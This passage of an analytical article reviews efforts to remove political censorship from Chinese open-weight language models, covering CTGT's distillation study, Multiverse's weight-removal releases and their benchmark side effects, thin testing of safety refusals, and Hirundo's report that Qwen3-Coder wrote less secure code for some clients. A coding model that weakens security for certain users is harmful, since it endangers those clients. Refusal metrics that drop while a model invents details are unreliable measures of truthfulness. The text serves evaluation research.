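In July 2026, CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, examined a different method called distillation, which trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher. Semafor reports that a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a student trained on its outputs said that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested the models on 152 pairs of prompts, each made up of a prompt about China and a similar prompt that did not mention it. AI models from four American companies judged the answers.

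This result is useful to someone who wants to train on a Chinese model's outputs without copying its censorship, but it doesn't show what facts DeepSeek V4 Flash has stored. Unless the DeepSeek outputs described the camps, the student must have learned about them elsewhere, most likely in its own pretraining. It could then answer correctly even if the teacher's weights contained nothing about them. CTGT would have had to elicit the facts from the teacher itself to find out what it had stored. The student's answers before distillation also matter, because if it already described the camps accurately, distillation merely failed to censor it.

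Censorship sometimes passes from teacher to student. Llama-3.3-70B refused none of Rager and colleagues' political topics, but it began to refuse them after DeepSeek retrained it. Nous suspects something similar in Nemotron. The censorship did not carry over in the one pair of models CTGT studied, and CTGT did not establish why. The outcome may depend on whether the training set contains the teacher's political answers.

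### Side effects and missing measurements

Makers who test for side effects usually start with general ability. Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. The company says it removed the weights responsible for political restrictions in two Chinese models, then ran what it calls a healing process to maintain their accuracy. The modified GLM 5.1 rose from 25.60 to 30.16 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but fell from 42 to 38 on TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The modified Qwen fell from 58.53 to 55.07 on IFBench, a test of following instructions, and from 82.01 to 79.47 on LiveCodeBench. These changes are modest, but they are little evidence of how accurately the models describe history, because a model can write good programs and still invent details about 1989.

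The other releases come with less detail. Nous says Arete kept its ability to carry out tasks. The hobbyist's adapter for Qwen3.6 passed all three basic checks, which covered a story, arithmetic and code. The adapted merged model passed seven of ten tests of using software tools, the same number as the unadapted model.

Safety refusals have been tested even less. The hobbyist's evaluation contained two requests that the model should refuse, and it refused both. This is weak evidence, because if an adapter had made the model comply with one in five harmful requests, it would still refuse two randomly chosen ones 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Multiverse says that its models continue to refuse harmful requests, but it used an internal benchmark. CTGT did not test such requests. Political and protective refusals overlap to different degrees in different models, so a good result for one release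 does not show that another still refuses harmful requests.

Decensoring may also affect tasks that seem unrelated to politics. Hirundo, a company that sells fixes for open-weight models, asked Qwen3-Coder to write the same web service for different clients. The anoni.net community reports that known attacks broke into 70% of the programs written for an American defence contractor and 59% of those written for a Chinese one. After Hirundo trained the model to drop its political bias, the share of censored, biased or propagandistic answers on the company's own test fell from 46.6% to 4.0%, and the security gap between the two contractors' programs was no longer statistically significant. One gap between the American contractor and a neutral client remained. Hirundo tested one model on one task, which it chose because the gap had been clearest there in a small earlier sample.

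Of these measurements, the refusal rate is the easiest to improve without making a model more truthful, because it falls just as far if the model starts giving the official account, invents details or repeats its fine-tuning data. Arete's accuracy score measures whether answers are correct, but not whether the facts in them came from Qwen or Inkling.

An earlier Multiverse release would be a better starting point for that question. Multiverse Computing's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025) reports that the company edited the model without new training data and published the code and data sets it used to evaluate censorship and safety. Outside researchers could therefore look for recovered facts by running the published prompts on the original and edited models and checking each new claim against independent sources.
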